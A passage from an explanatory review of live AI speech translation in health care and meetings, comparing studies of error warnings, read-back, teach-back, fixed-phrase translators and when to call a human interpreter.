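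These highlights were also better than any live system could produce, because the researchers computed them from a correct transcript, which doesn't exist while somebody is talking. A real detector would flag some correct text and miss some errors, so both accuracy and scores would probably fall.

Showing the French transcript seemed to help people with intermediate French, whose accuracy rose from 60% to 71%, presumably because they could see where Whisper had misheard. Accuracy fell from 64% to 61% among people with basic French. Fluent speakers' accuracy stayed at 70% but their scores dropped, and Han and colleagues suggest they may have listened less carefully once they had something to read.

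Much of this could be chance, because each combination of language level and display had only four to seven people. The fall in accuracy for those with basic French amounts to about two answers among four people. A transcript could plausibly help readers who know some of the language, but this experiment alone doesn't establish that.

After each question, participants also saw whether they had chosen well. Most improved with practice, but those with basic French didn't clearly improve. They tended to request more replacements instead, which is reasonable when they couldn't predict the penalty. Practice with feedback may therefore work well for training people who know some of the language but poorly for those who know almost none.

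### Marks on transcripts and links in summaries

People reading a transcript in their own language understand the words, so marking possible errors ought to help them more. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 36 native German speakers corrected transcripts while the audio played once. In some transcripts, a wavy red line like a spellchecker's marked words with low confidence scores from the speech recogniser.

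Underlining made little difference to how much participants reduced the word error rate. They reduced it by 47% without underlines, by 48% with a moderate number, and by 45% with many more, covering 13% to 21% of the words. Moderate underlining did affect where people looked, since they were much more likely to edit an error if it was underlined. If they corrected more of the underlined errors but no more errors in total, they must have missed more of the others.

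The confidence scores used to underline words were not very good at identifying errors. For nine recognisers, Kuhn and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for each transcript, which required already knowing the right answers. Even so, about half of the flagged words were correct, and about half of the errors had no flag. These figures also exclude 7,489 words that the recognisers had dropped. A missing word has no confidence score, so no threshold could flag a dropped word such as "not".

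Participants in this experiment could hear the speech, whereas a deaf reader who sees an underlined word can only guess what the speaker said instead. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) compared five ways of marking uncertain words in classroom captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, looking at which were easy to notice without being distracting and which readers preferred. These findings are useful for choosing a design, but they don't show whether the marks helped anyone understand the lesson. Kuhn and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier caption studies, including one in which users wanted such marks beforehand but then found them neither useful nor disruptive.

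Marks work better when readers have and understand both versions. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), people who compared a text with its translation caught more critical errors when the differences were highlighted. The improvement was clearest for negation errors, which people often missed completely without highlights, even though they had both texts and were looking for mistakes. A bilingual colleague who glances over the alcohol instruction might therefore also miss the lost "no".

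Links to the source can help readers check a summary. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked each phrase of an AI summary to the passage that supported it. Readers answered questions faster and more accurately with the links, particularly when the summary contained hallucinations. The experiment used only one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question. Links also help only if the reader can open and understand the source. A colleague who missed a meeting may be able to do that, but a patient usually can't.

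Links, like underlining, are attached only to words that appear in the output. A reader could follow every link in a clinical note, find that each statement is true, and never learn that the patient had mentioned an allergy that the note left out.

### Warnings inside a chat

*An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication* (Li, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing warnings on the recipient of a message. Its 1,860 responses came from speakers of English, Chinese and Japanese. Participants went through a scripted chat with a supposed foreign partner and chose one of three replies at each turn. They did this once with warnings about mistranslated messages and once without. Some warnings were about messages the participant had received, and others were about messages they had sent.

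About 70% rated the warnings as helpful, and their comments suggest why. English and Chinese speakers said that warnings helped them recognize an odd phrase as a translation error rather than a joke or slang. Japanese speakers had taken some errors for ordinary Japanese, which often omits the subject or object. In the translated chats that Robertson and Díaz studied, people likewise attributed the machine's mistakes to their partner's tone or vocabulary. A warning can correct that misunderstanding even if it doesn't show what the partner meant.

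About three quarters of participants chose different replies when they saw warnings, either directly because of the warnings or because an earlier choice had changed the chat. But some people would have changed their answers the second time anyway, and the experiment had no group that did the chat twice without warnings. Li and colleagues also didn't measure whether the new replies were better.

The errors were far from silent, since even without a warning, more than 70% of English and Chinese speakers and just over half of Japanese speakers said they had noticed errors. The researchers produced them with a deliberately poor translation system, followed by twenty further rounds through Google Translate. The warnings were also always right, whereas a real app would warn about many good messages and miss some of the plausible errors that people most need to be warned about.

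In this experiment, 103 participants said they had changed a reply because the lack of a warning assured them that the translation was correct. They were right, but this result should worry designers because the same people would also trust any errors that a real detector missed.

### Designing a display

Together, these experiments support showing people something in a language they can read. A red mark on "Tome" is useless to the clinician in the alcohol example. But if a question table included the right question, she could see that the two answers conflict without knowing any Spanish or trusting the software's assessment of its own output.

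Verdicts such as "good translation" are quicker to read, and physicians surveyed by Mehandru and colleagues said they most wanted a simple indication of whether the translation was correct. But people who can't check a verdict tend to follow it, so it should come from a detector that rarely misses dangerous errors. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality estimation with backtranslation. One way would be to show the backtranslation of every sentence that contains a dose, a date or a negation, whatever its quality score. None of the four experiments tested this. When Zouhar and colleagues added highlights to backtranslation, the combination did no better than backtranslation alone.

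An app also needs to be careful about what it displays when it finds no errors. It could list what it compared, such as the medicine, the dose and the date, and leave the rest unmarked, instead of showing a general message such as "AI did not detect any errors". To catch omissions, it has to build that list from the facts in the original.

A warning should give the user something to do. Rewording is the easiest option for a speaker, but the app should then show her a new backtranslation, because the new wording can translate worse. If two attempts fail, the app could offer to call an interpreter. Without such options, people may only become anxious or learn to ignore the warning.

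Developers shouldn't judge a display by whether users find it helpful. In Ki and colleagues' experiment, explanations were as popular as displays that worked better. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, backtranslations made people more confident but no more successful. A better test would count how many harmful translations people approve and how many good ones they refuse, with errors about as frequent as in practice.

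### Listeners have less time and different needs

Most of these results concern senders or readers who had time to think. Ki and colleagues' participants took about 15 minutes over 20 translations, or 45 seconds each, and those in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment typically spent 49 seconds on a message. If a patient paused that long after every sentence, a ten-minute appointment would take an hour.

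The listener also needs a different display. Backtranslation helps the clinician because it returns the message to English, but a patient who speaks only Spanish can't use it. Ki and colleagues note that the explanation would have to be in the recipient's language and that the question table would need rebuilding. Highlights, the weakest display for senders, might suit a recipient better because he can read the marked words. If the app marked "diez" (ten) as doubtful, he could ask, "Did you say ten?" But highlights would not show him that a "no" had been left out. If he were listening through headphones, the app would have to interrupt the speech or add a sound to warn him.

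We also can't expect a live app's warnings to be as reliable as those in the simulated chats. Čechovič and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro look for misunderstandings in their recorded video calls. It found 77% of them, but only 47% of the passages it flagged were real misunderstandings. That is better than it sounds, because the people in those calls had missed many of the misunderstandings. However, the model had human-corrected English translations of the whole conversation and didn't have to respond in real time. A newer model might do better with the same material, but in a live call it would still have to work from faulty, unfinished text.

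Even people with time to study the record disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. In each of five meetings, one annotator rejected four of Gemini's suggestions while the other rejected none. A listener would have to make the same judgment in a second or two, while the speaker kept talking.

*How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?* (2024) notes that few studies have examined how the display of live translation affects what people understand. Text that changes as the system revises it can already make readers go back over words they have read, and warnings would distract them further. To find out whether warnings are worth that distraction, researchers would have to plant plausible errors in live conversations, use a detector that is often wrong, and record whether the listener asks about the right sentence. None of the experiments here did that.

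## How can errors be caught while the conversation is still going on?

A warning helps only if the software flags the sentence that contains the error. People can also arrange the conversation so that they notice errors without detection software, for example by having the listener repeat a dose back. Researchers have tried some of these procedures on real telephone calls and others only in simulations, and a few are still proposals.

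| Procedure | Errors it can expose | Cost in time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating doses, dates and names | Wrong or missing words in the repeated part | 13 seconds a call | Real calls between staff who shared a language |
| Restating the message in one's own words | Wrong instructions, if the answer depends on them | About 20 seconds of app delay | Inference from other studies |
| Interpreting turn by turn | Errors from translating before the sentence ends | Perhaps three times as long as a shared language | No direct comparison |
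| Questions from the system | Misheard or dropped words | About five interruptions a minute | Recorded meetings with simulated replies |
| Correcting speaker labels | Words under the wrong name | 18.5 seconds a correction | Simulated users, and a pilot with three of the researchers |
| Sentences translated in advance | Misheard questions, before the patient hears them | Rewording when no sentence fits | Doctors interviewing actors |
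| Handover to an interpreter | Anything the interpreter rechecks | The wait for an interpreter | Proposal |

### Reading back doses, dates and names

In a read-back, the speaker gives a piece of information, the listener repeats it, and the speaker confirms or corrects it. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* describes a trial at three health care organizations, where anyone who took a call about a critical laboratory result had to repeat the result. Over 822 calls, the read-backs exposed 29 errors (3.5%), which the callers then corrected. Each read-back took 12.8 seconds, or about six minutes for every error caught.

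Repeating a word doesn't help much if the wrong word sounds like the right one. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a nurse who heard an order for clonidine, a blood pressure drug, as Klonopin, which treats seizures and panic attacks. If she had read back "Klonopin", the prescriber might well have heard "clonidine". *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, by NCC MERP, an American council on medication safety, therefore calls for a second clue. The speaker can spell the drug's name, give both its brand and generic names, or say what it is for. For numbers, it recommends saying "fifty milligrams" and then "five zero milligrams", so that nobody hears "fifteen".

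A second clue can also help a listener who doesn't understand the original. Suppose a clinic offers an appointment on "Tuesday, January 12" in 2027, and the app turns "twelve" into "twenty". A patient who checks his calendar will see that January 20 is a Wednesday and ask about it. If the clinic had given only the date, he would have had no reason to ask. But the app may remove some clues, for example by joining "five zero" back into "fifty" before translating it.

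People also forget to read things back, even when they know they should. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* examined trauma care, where a team member is supposed to repeat each spoken order and have it confirmed. Staff did this for 111 of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 blood orders. Patients haven't been trained to read things back, so the clinician or the app would have to prompt them every time.

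### When the repetition goes through the same machine

If the patient repeats the dose in Spanish, the clinician still depends on the app to translate what he said, but this is often good enough. If the app drops the "no" from the alcohol instruction, the patient will repeat "Tome esto con alcohol." The app will probably translate that correctly as "Take this with alcohol," and the clinician will notice the error at once. Read-back can expose an omission that leaves no wrong word for a detector to mark, provided the patient repeats the whole instruction and not just the number of tablets.

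Suppose the app gets 3% of doses wrong in each direction, and the errors are independent. In 1,000 read-backs, about 30 patients hear the wrong dose. A second error would hide the first only if it restored the original number, so at most about one of the 30 would go unnoticed. The app would also get about 29 correct doses wrong when patients repeat them back, so roughly half of the mismatches would be false alarms. The clinician can't tell which mismatches are false alarms, but in either case she should say the dose again in a different way.

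Asking a patient to repeat an instruction through the app may not reveal a mistranslation, because errors in the two directions may not be independent. In Khoong and colleagues' test of discharge instructions, "hold the kidney medicine" became a Spanish instruction to keep it. If a patient repeated that and the same ambiguity led the app to translate "keep" as "hold", the clinician would hear her own words and confirm a dangerous mistake.

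Using earlier dialogue as context could have the same effect. Suppose a clinician says "four tablets" and a Mandarin-speaking patient hears "ten". The patient repeats "ten", but the recogniser can't distinguish the two words, which sound similar in Mandarin. If the app uses the clinician's "four" as context, it may transcribe the patient's answer as "four" too. Context normally makes recognition more accurate, but here it would hide the misunderstanding that the read-back was meant to catch.

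The safest read-back doesn't use the app. The patient can write the number down, point to a date on a calendar or count out tomorrow's tablets. These methods take almost no effort and the app can't mistranslate them, but none of the studies in this section tested them with a machine interpreter.

### Asking the listener to explain

In teach-back, the patient restates the message in his own words or explains what he will do, because he could repeat an instruction perfectly without understanding it. The clinician usually presents this as a check on her explanation, so that it doesn't feel like a test.

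Suppose a clinician tells a patient to take one tablet twice a day, but the app translates this into Spanish as two tablets twice a day. She hands him a box of 20 and asks, "How will you take these at home, and how long will the box last?" He answers, "Two with breakfast and two with dinner, so it will last five days." She expected one tablet each time and ten days, so she knows something is wrong. Even if the app mistranslated his "two" as "one", the five days wouldn't match the ten she expected.

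Suppose the app makes the same error, but she asks only, "Can you tell me how you'll take these?" He answers, "With breakfast and with dinner, until the box is empty." The answer is in his own words, and the app translates it correctly. But it fits either dose, so she says "Perfect" and he goes home to take double the correct dose.

The clinician therefore needs a question whose answer would differ if the dose were wrong. Asking for the number of tablets is better than asking for a general explanation, and also asking how long the box will last is better still. This is an inference from how silent errors arise, because none of the interpreting tests described so far used teach-back. With an app as slow as LingualAI, which needed 9.7 seconds per message, translating the question and answer would add about 20 seconds to the time spent speaking.

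### Speaking in turns

*Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) distinguishes consecutive mode, in which the system waits for the speaker to finish a sentence or turn, from simultaneous mode, in which it translates while she is still talking. Waiting avoids errors like the premature "I took the tablets" in the German example. It also gives the speaker time to read her own transcript and watch the listener's face while the translation plays. It doesn't fix a word that the speech recogniser got wrong or the translation program misinterpreted. Short turns help more, because a patient who hears a dose, a warning and an appointment at once is likely to repeat back only some of them.

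The slower mode lengthens a conversation considerably. Sixty turns of five seconds each take five minutes between people who share a language, but would take almost 15 with LingualAI's delay. There may also be a social disadvantage, since *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada*, a review, cites research linking simultaneous interpreting with patients feeling respected. Simultaneous mode is the obvious choice for a lecture, where nobody expects to reply to each sentence. The slower mode is probably worth the delay for instructions about medicines, although the tests described earlier don't compare the two modes on the same conversation.

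### Questions from the system

*Ask, Don't Guess* describes a live transcription system that asks the speaker to repeat words it has probably misheard. After each piece of a word, it estimates how many errors a repetition would fix:

m = e × [(1 − d) + d × ℓ]

Here e is the chance of an error that a repetition would fix, d is the chance that the error consists of dropped words, and ℓ is the likely number of dropped words. If e is 60%, d is 50% and ℓ is 3, then m is 1.2 errors. When the expected benefit of asking outweighs the disruption, the system quotes the words on either side of the gap and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. The recogniser transcribes the reply, and a language model edits only that part of the transcript.

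This design has two advantages over underlining words with low confidence scores. It checks audio for which the recogniser produced no text, so it may detect a dropped "not". It also learns which errors a repetition can fix, by comparing the recogniser's transcripts from a distant microphone with those from one near the speaker. It should therefore ask less often about words that sound identical, which the recogniser would get wrong again.

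On recorded office meetings, the system removed 16% of word errors when the "reply" came from the speaker's own headset microphone, and 23% when a synthetic voice read out the correct words. The 16% reduction is more realistic, and would lower a word error rate of 30% to about 25%. For these results, the researchers limited interruptions to six units a minute, counting each question as one unit and each repeated word as a twentieth of a unit. That works out at about one question every 12 seconds.

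That would be too disruptive in a meeting. When the system asked a question every half a minute or so, it removed only about as many errors as a language model that chose among the recogniser's alternative transcripts without asking any questions. Asking only about doses, names and negations would be far less disruptive, but the test counted all words equally, so it doesn't show how well that would work. The researchers also warn that speakers whose accents are rare in the training data may be interrupted more often.

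A system that asks the user a clarifying question may still fail to use the answer. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) presents two examples from a system that asks several questions in a row. In one, the questions reduced the word error rate of a garbled financial statement from 41.0% to 2.4%. In the other, the user spelled out a name, "D-U-N-Z-O", and the system still wrote "Zoe". Someone who has just spelled out a name will probably assume the system has it right, so the final transcript needs checking too.

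Most ideas for catching errors during interpreting are still untested. Fantinuoli proposes that a machine interpreter should monitor its confidence, ask speakers to repeat or rephrase, and ask what technical terms mean when the stakes are high. His sample instruction for a language model tells it to paraphrase cautiously and add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful words, if recognition confidence falls below 0.75 or estimated translation quality below 0.6. He presents the thresholds as an illustration that would need calibrating.

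Part of that instruction would be dangerous in a clinic, because "Take approximately four tablets" is worse than a question about the number, and leaving out doubtful words would create silent omissions. If a dose is uncertain, the app should stop and request clarification.

### What products show when they are unsure

According to Fantinuoli, machine interpreters given doubtful input typically produce the most probable translation without signaling any uncertainty to the listener. He is describing current systems in general, so individual products may do better. No Barrier, which sells medical interpreting software, argues on its blog that medical tools should notify users when confidence is low. That is a reasonable demand, but it isn't evidence that any product meets it.

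Many products display a transcript, including all five that Ding tested, but ordinary text looks the same whether the recogniser's confidence was high or low.

A clinic can test whether an app flags unclear speech by giving it a sentence that nobody could understand with confidence, such as one where a cough half covers the dose. If the app plays a translation without marking the unclear part or asking about it, staff shouldn't assume that a translation is right because it came without a warning. They should repeat the test after updates, because the app's behaviour may change.

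### Correcting speaker labels during a meeting

People in a meeting know who said what, so they can correct a transcript's speaker labels if the system makes the errors easy to see. He, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, built a system for this. (They are not the team behind *MS-Bench*.)

Each participant first records a few seconds of speech. During the meeting, the system transcribes the conversation and labels the speakers. After every ten stretches of speech, a language model summarizes what each person said, and the system displays the summary. These summaries averaged 38 words, compared with 153 for the transcript, which the researchers had found impossible to follow while talking.

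Suppose the summary credits Sara with a remark about overfitting that Rosa made. Someone can correct this by saying the system's wake word and then, "It wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." A language model finds the remark and reassigns it to Rosa. If the passage lasts 5 to 20 seconds, the system also keeps it as another sample of Rosa's voice, which helps it recognise her later.

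He and colleagues tested this on 16 recorded meetings, with GPT-4o playing the users:

| System | Diarization error rate | Speech given to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 36.3% | 22.1% |
| Automatic splitting of mixed passages | 31.6% | 17.3% |
| Splitting and corrections | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| Splitting, corrections and new voice samples | 24.7% | 10.4% |

The full system cut the amount of speech attributed to the wrong person by more than half. Part of that gain came from splitting passages that contained several speakers, which needs no help from users. Moving the corrected passages made the overall score slightly worse. The rest of the gain came from the new voice samples, so the corrections helped mainly by providing those samples.

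One reason may be that the simulated users made mistakes. When the researchers checked simulated corrections for eight other meetings, 78.9% were accurate. The summary can also be wrong when the transcript is right, which leads a user to "correct" a label that had no error. But GPT-4o could compare each summary with the true transcript, whereas real participants would be busy talking and might miss more errors. The test also used headset recordings and left out overlapping speech, where attribution is hardest.

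Three of the researchers tried a simpler version in their own meetings. They made 13 corrections in 51 minutes, and the system detected nine of them. The median correction took 18.5 seconds. The simulated users made a correction every 104.5 seconds. At that rate, corrections would take up about a sixth of a meeting. It would make more sense to check labels only when someone makes a promise or the group reaches a decision. A summary of who has agreed to do what, shown before people leave, would probably catch the wrongly assigned deposit in the example of Asha and Ben.

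### Sentences translated in advance

Clinicians ask many of the same questions every day, so human translators can translate them beforehand. BabelDr, developed by Geneva University Hospitals and the University of Geneva, combines these prepared translations with speech recognition. *A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings* (Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2019) describes how a doctor uses it. She chooses a topic such as abdominal pain and asks a question in her own words. The system matches it to the closest of about 25,000 prepared sentences and shows her that sentence in French. If she asked "Is your temperature high?", she sees "Do you have fever?" The patient hears the translation only after she approves the sentence, and answers by nodding or pointing.

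This is more reliable than backtranslation because the doctor approves a sentence that a person has already translated, and no program translates anything afterwards. If the system mishears her question, she sees the wrong sentence on her screen before it reaches the patient. She can still approve the wrong sentence, since the list contains both "Do you have fever?" and "Have you had fever recently?"

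The drawback is that many questions never get through. In *BabelDr vs Google Translate* (Bouillon, Gerlach and colleagues, 2017), five doctors and four medical students interviewed Arabic-speaking actors with each system. Of the doctors' 156 attempts with BabelDr, 47 (30%) never reached the patient, mostly because the system didn't cover what the doctor had said. That is frustrating, but the doctor knows the question didn't get through and can rephrase it. With Google Translate, 93% of attempts reached the patient, but evaluators judged only 38% of those translations correct.

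| Test | Correct translations, BabelDr | Correct translations, Google | Correct diagnoses, BabelDr | Correct diagnoses, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 2017 | 93% | 38% | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Pharmacies, 2023 | 95% | 90% | All | All |

The second row comes from *BabelDr vs. Google Translate* (2023), in which eight pharmacists interviewed Arabic-speaking actors. The gap was a little wider for speakers of Arabic dialects, at 92% to 85%. The two tests used different tasks and evaluators, but Google Translate had clearly caught up a great deal, and general systems have improved since. The argument for prepared sentences now depends less on average accuracy than on the doctor knowing exactly which sentence the patient will hear.

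Spechbach and colleagues also had 12 doctors use BabelDr to diagnose two actors each, and all 24 diagnoses were correct. The median interview took 13 minutes 37 seconds for a bladder infection and 16 minutes 37 seconds for kidney pain. Half the doctors felt constrained by the tool. The conditions were favourable, since the doctors knew the main complaint in advance and the researchers had made sure the relevant questions were on the list. The study also didn't compare BabelDr with an interpreter.

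Prepared sentences work worst when the patient needs to say something unexpected. Ji, Bouillon and Seligman (2023), in *Enhancing Speech Translation in Medical Emergencies with Pictographs*, discuss a version of BabelDr in which patients answer by choosing pictures, but they can still choose only from the pictures provided. BabelDr's developers acknowledge in *A Speech-enabled Fixed-phrase Translator for Healthcare Accessibility* (2021) that it is "far from solving the problem of miscommunication". In a six-week trial cited in *Language Translation Apps in Health Care Settings*, most nursing staff found a German app with preset phrases helpful, but some found it impractical and too time-consuming.

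A clinic could use prepared sentences for allergies, doses and warnings, and a general app for everything else. That seems sensible, but these studies tested BabelDr only as a complete replacement. Staff would also have to switch to the prepared sentences when it mattered, and the Pennsylvania trooper who had translated consent forms didn't switch to them.

### Calling in a human interpreter

Some conversations should move to a human interpreter partway through, but it is hard to decide when. The simplest rule is to call one when the app is visibly failing, for instance after two unsuccessful read-backs. This rule catches garbled speech and nonsense, but not silent errors.

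Clinics therefore also need triggers that don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Certain topics could require an interpreter from the start, such as consent to surgery or a change of medicine. More generally, an interpreter is worth waiting for when:

p × H > C

A clinician should call an interpreter if p × H is greater than C, where p is the chance of a harmful error that nobody catches, H is the harm it would do, and C is the harm done by waiting. Suppose a wrong dose would be 200 times as bad as a ten-minute wait. The clinician should then call if p is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Google Translate made significant errors in roughly 3% of sentences in spoken Spanish. If read-back caught four out of five of these, 0.6% would remain, so the clinician should still call. For "Take a seat," an error would do less harm than the wait, so the clinician can use the app.

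The numbers for H and C are judgments, and a two-hour wait would change the answer. None of the studies described here tested an automatic handover. The closest evidence is Han and colleagues' experiment, in which highlights led people to request professional translations too often. An app that calls in an interpreter for every doubtful word would have the same problem.

A handover also doesn't correct earlier errors. An interpreter who joins after ten minutes may assume that the clinician and the patient agree on everything so far, and the app's transcript could mislead her if it contains the same errors. She should begin by asking the patient which medicines he takes, what he is allergic to and what he thinks the clinician has told him to do.

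## When is an unchecked AI intermediary acceptable, and who answers for its errors?

When no interpreter is available, clinic staff have to choose between using an app that nobody in the room can check, delaying the conversation, and managing without either. Much of the dispute about these apps arises because critics usually compare them with a trained interpreter, while supporters compare them with no help at all.

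### The case for restricting machine interpreting

Lopez Vera objects mainly on grounds of fairness, arguing that hospitals that routinely replace interpreters with AI will normalise a lower standard of care for patients who don't speak the majority language. Speakers of languages with little text or speech for training AI would get the lowest standard. Vieira, in *AI Translation in Critical Services*, adds that AI is more likely to fail in the languages where professionals are hardest to find. The results for Burmese and Swahili described earlier fit this pattern.

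In MedBound Times' *AI translation is Replacing Interpreters in GP Care*, Anne Cronin and Anthony Kelly of the University of Limerick conclude that doctors should stop using AI tools not designed and tested for medical interpreting. They and their colleagues reviewed international studies from 2017 to 2024 and found doctors using Google Translate in place of interpreters, but no evidence that anyone had tested it for patient safety in general practice. Advocates for refugees and migrants preferred human interpreters, particularly in maternity and mental health care, and patients worried about where their information would go.

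The lack of safety tests is a good reason not to trust an app, but it doesn't show that a patient is better off without one. The review also predates the 2026 tests that compared apps directly with interpreters. Lopez Vera, one of the strongest critics, sets aside the question of whether AI is better than no interpretation, but accepts that it may serve as a supplement when no professional is available. That would allow some of the uses that supporters care about most.

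Interpreters' organisations also want limits. The Interpreting SAFE AI Task Force, a mainly American group, issued guidance in 2024 that stressed users' autonomy, safety, openness about quality and accountability for errors. Interpreters have a financial interest here, as vendors do. But interpreters also have a professional duty to correct their own mistakes, which the apps lack. Under the standards of the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, an interpreter who realises that she left out a "not" must speak up.

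### The case for using it

There aren't enough interpreters. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters, according to Austin's *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (2026). Tallaght University Hospital in Dublin made 10,793 interpreter bookings across 64 languages in 17 months, according to Echo Live's *Dublin hospital hired interpreters for foreign-language patients nearly 11,000 times*. No hospital could keep interpreters for all those languages on site overnight.

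Staff already use translation apps when they can't readily get an interpreter. In a 2024 survey of 2,520 British professionals in health care, social care, emergency services, law and policing, Vieira found that 33% had used AI translation at work. One counsellor typed a message into Google Translate because the interpreter hadn't turned up and the client spoke no English. An emergency doctor said it could take ten minutes just to find a cordless handset to call an interpreter. A social worker had to attend a parent's arrest at home at the last minute, and finding a telephone interpreter would have taken 30 to 40 minutes.

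The alternative to an unchecked AI intermediary is often worse than critics assume. Imperial College London reports that hospitals in North West London don't use interpreters consistently when discharging patients. Many families hear about medicines and follow-up care in English or through an informal translation that nobody has checked. If a relative interprets, the patient may be unwilling to mention a pregnancy or violence at home.

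Professionals can fail badly too. In 2011, a Spanish-speaking man in Portland, Oregon, called for an ambulance because his wife was struggling to breathe. The interpreter got the postcode wrong, so the ambulance went to the wrong address, and the woman stopped breathing while she waited. Vieira describes this case but warns against using human error as an excuse to lower the standard for everyone. He also fears that people will lose skills in the long run. The same concern appears in Ireland's first national guidance on AI in health and social care, according to The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns* (2026).

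Limiting apps to harmless topics is hard because a harmless topic can lead to a risky one within a sentence. A food service assistant in Vieira's survey used an app to find out what patients wanted to eat and what they were allergic to. Other respondents used AI for purposes that were risky from the start, such as consent to a procedure, advice about medicines and interviews with witnesses.

### Evidence from emergency departments

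AI translation that is acceptable in an emergency department may not be acceptable elsewhere. Emergency departments are where waiting can do the most harm, so an app may be worth using there even with an error rate that would be unacceptable at a booked appointment. *Lost in translation*, an Irish newspaper column that presents AI translation as good news, argues that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places (Emerson, December 2026). That sounds reasonable because emergency departments are noisy and their patients may be very ill, but the greater tolerance for error makes success there weaker evidence about other settings than it seems.

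In 2024, Southern Trust's emergency departments at Craigavon and Daisy Hill hospitals in Northern Ireland began using a pocket translation device. According to the trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024), the device was for patients who arrived without an interpreter, or whose language the trust couldn't match in time. It let staff start the consultation instead of cancelling it. The trust intended the device to supplement interpreting services, not replace them.

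In BBC's *Translation tech tackles health language barriers*, Madalina Moisa, who worked at the Craigavon front desk, recalled learning from a translation device that a Polish patient was worried about chest pain. This is close to an ideal use because the message was short, the patient could point to his chest if staff looked puzzled, and a false alarm would have led to little more than a heart tracing. The opposite error would be more dangerous. If the device translated "chest pain" as "tiredness", staff could leave the patient in the waiting room.

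The trust published favourable comments from staff but no accuracy figures. Staff who don't speak Polish can tell whether the device saved time but not how often it was wrong.

St James's Hospital in Dublin sought a similar tool in July 2026. It had hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, mostly in person and for less than an hour (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish made up about 70% of the assignments. All five languages have plenty of text online, so a tool might handle much of the hospital's demand fairly well.

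The hospital wants the tool for urgent needs and for short appointments where patients answer quick questions about their medical history. The second use is harder to defend, because a wrong answer to a quick question like "Are you allergic to penicillin?" could kill someone.

In Australia, Monash Health is testing an AI translation tool it is developing with the company Heidi. The trial initially covers ten common languages, and 45% of patients in the network speak a language other than English at home (Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* says professional interpreters will remain critical, especially for complex care and sensitive conversations. This division is sensible if staff can recognise early enough that a conversation has become complex.

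### Comparing the expected harms

Staff can compare their options by estimating the harm to expect from each:

expected harm = p × H + D

Here p is the chance of a serious misunderstanding that nobody catches, H is the harm it would do, and D is the harm from delay. Suppose a patient has chest pain and an interpreter is 40 minutes away. All of these numbers are invented:

| Option | p | H | D | Expected harm |
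|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine now | 4% | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait for a professional | 1% | 100 | 6 | 7 |
| No interpreter | 20% | 100 | 0 | 20 |

The app is the best of these options, although it makes four times as many serious errors as the interpreter. Changing one number at a time can reverse the answer:

| Change | Machine now | Wait | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **4** | 7 | 20 |
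| The app's p is 12% in this patient's language | 12 | **7** | 20 |
| An interpreter can join by phone in 10 minutes | 4 | **2.5** | 20 |
| An error would do three times the harm | 12 | **9** | 60 |

The app is better than waiting only if:

(p for the app − p for the interpreter) × H < D

With the starting numbers, the left side is 3, and the harm from a 40-minute delay is 6. If that harm is proportional to the length of the delay, the two options tie at 20 minutes, and waiting is better if the interpreter can arrive in less time than that.

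The length of the wait matters particularly because the hospital can change it. A working handset at every bed and a contract with a telephone interpreting service could make the app the wrong choice for many patients. Cutting the interpreting budget would lengthen waits and make the app look better in every comparison. Lopez Vera's concern about normalising a lower standard is therefore worth taking seriously, even if each decision to use the app is correct at the time.

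When no professional interpreter can come, the alternative to the app is no interpreter. With the app's p at 12%, its expected harm is 12, still below the 20 for no interpreter. But people who can't communicate usually know it, so the doctor may take precautions that a silent error would give no reason to take, such as examining the patient more carefully, ordering another test or keeping him overnight. If these precautions halve the average harm of a misunderstanding, the expected harm without an interpreter falls to 10, less than the app's 12.

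Staff could also combine the options, using the app for urgent questions while the interpreter is on the way and then having her go over the answers. Suppose she catches three quarters of the app's serious errors before they do harm. The rest add 1 to the expected harm and her own errors add another 1. The total of 2 is lower than for any single option in the first table, but only if she actually rechecks what the app said.

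A hospital shouldn't base this decision on an average across all its patients. Suppose the app prevents 3 units of harm for each of 90 patients who speak common languages and adds 5 for each of 10 who don't. Total harm falls by 220 units, so the app seems a success, but those 10 patients would have been better off waiting. The hospital could avoid this by deciding separately for each language whether to approve the app.

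Vieira suggests judging a use by how stable and urgent the information is, how many people will receive it, and whether it may have legal value. By these criteria, a standard consent form is a poor candidate for unchecked AI translation. Its wording seldom changes, so a professional could have translated it in advance, and a mistake would affect every patient who signed it. A question about where someone's pain started is a much better candidate.

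### Consent when nobody shares a language

Vieira also wants the use of AI to be transparent and consensual. Lopez Vera points out that patients may not know that their words are going to an outside company, which may store them or use them for other purposes. But if staff ask for permission through the app, the patient has to rely on the app to understand what he is agreeing to.

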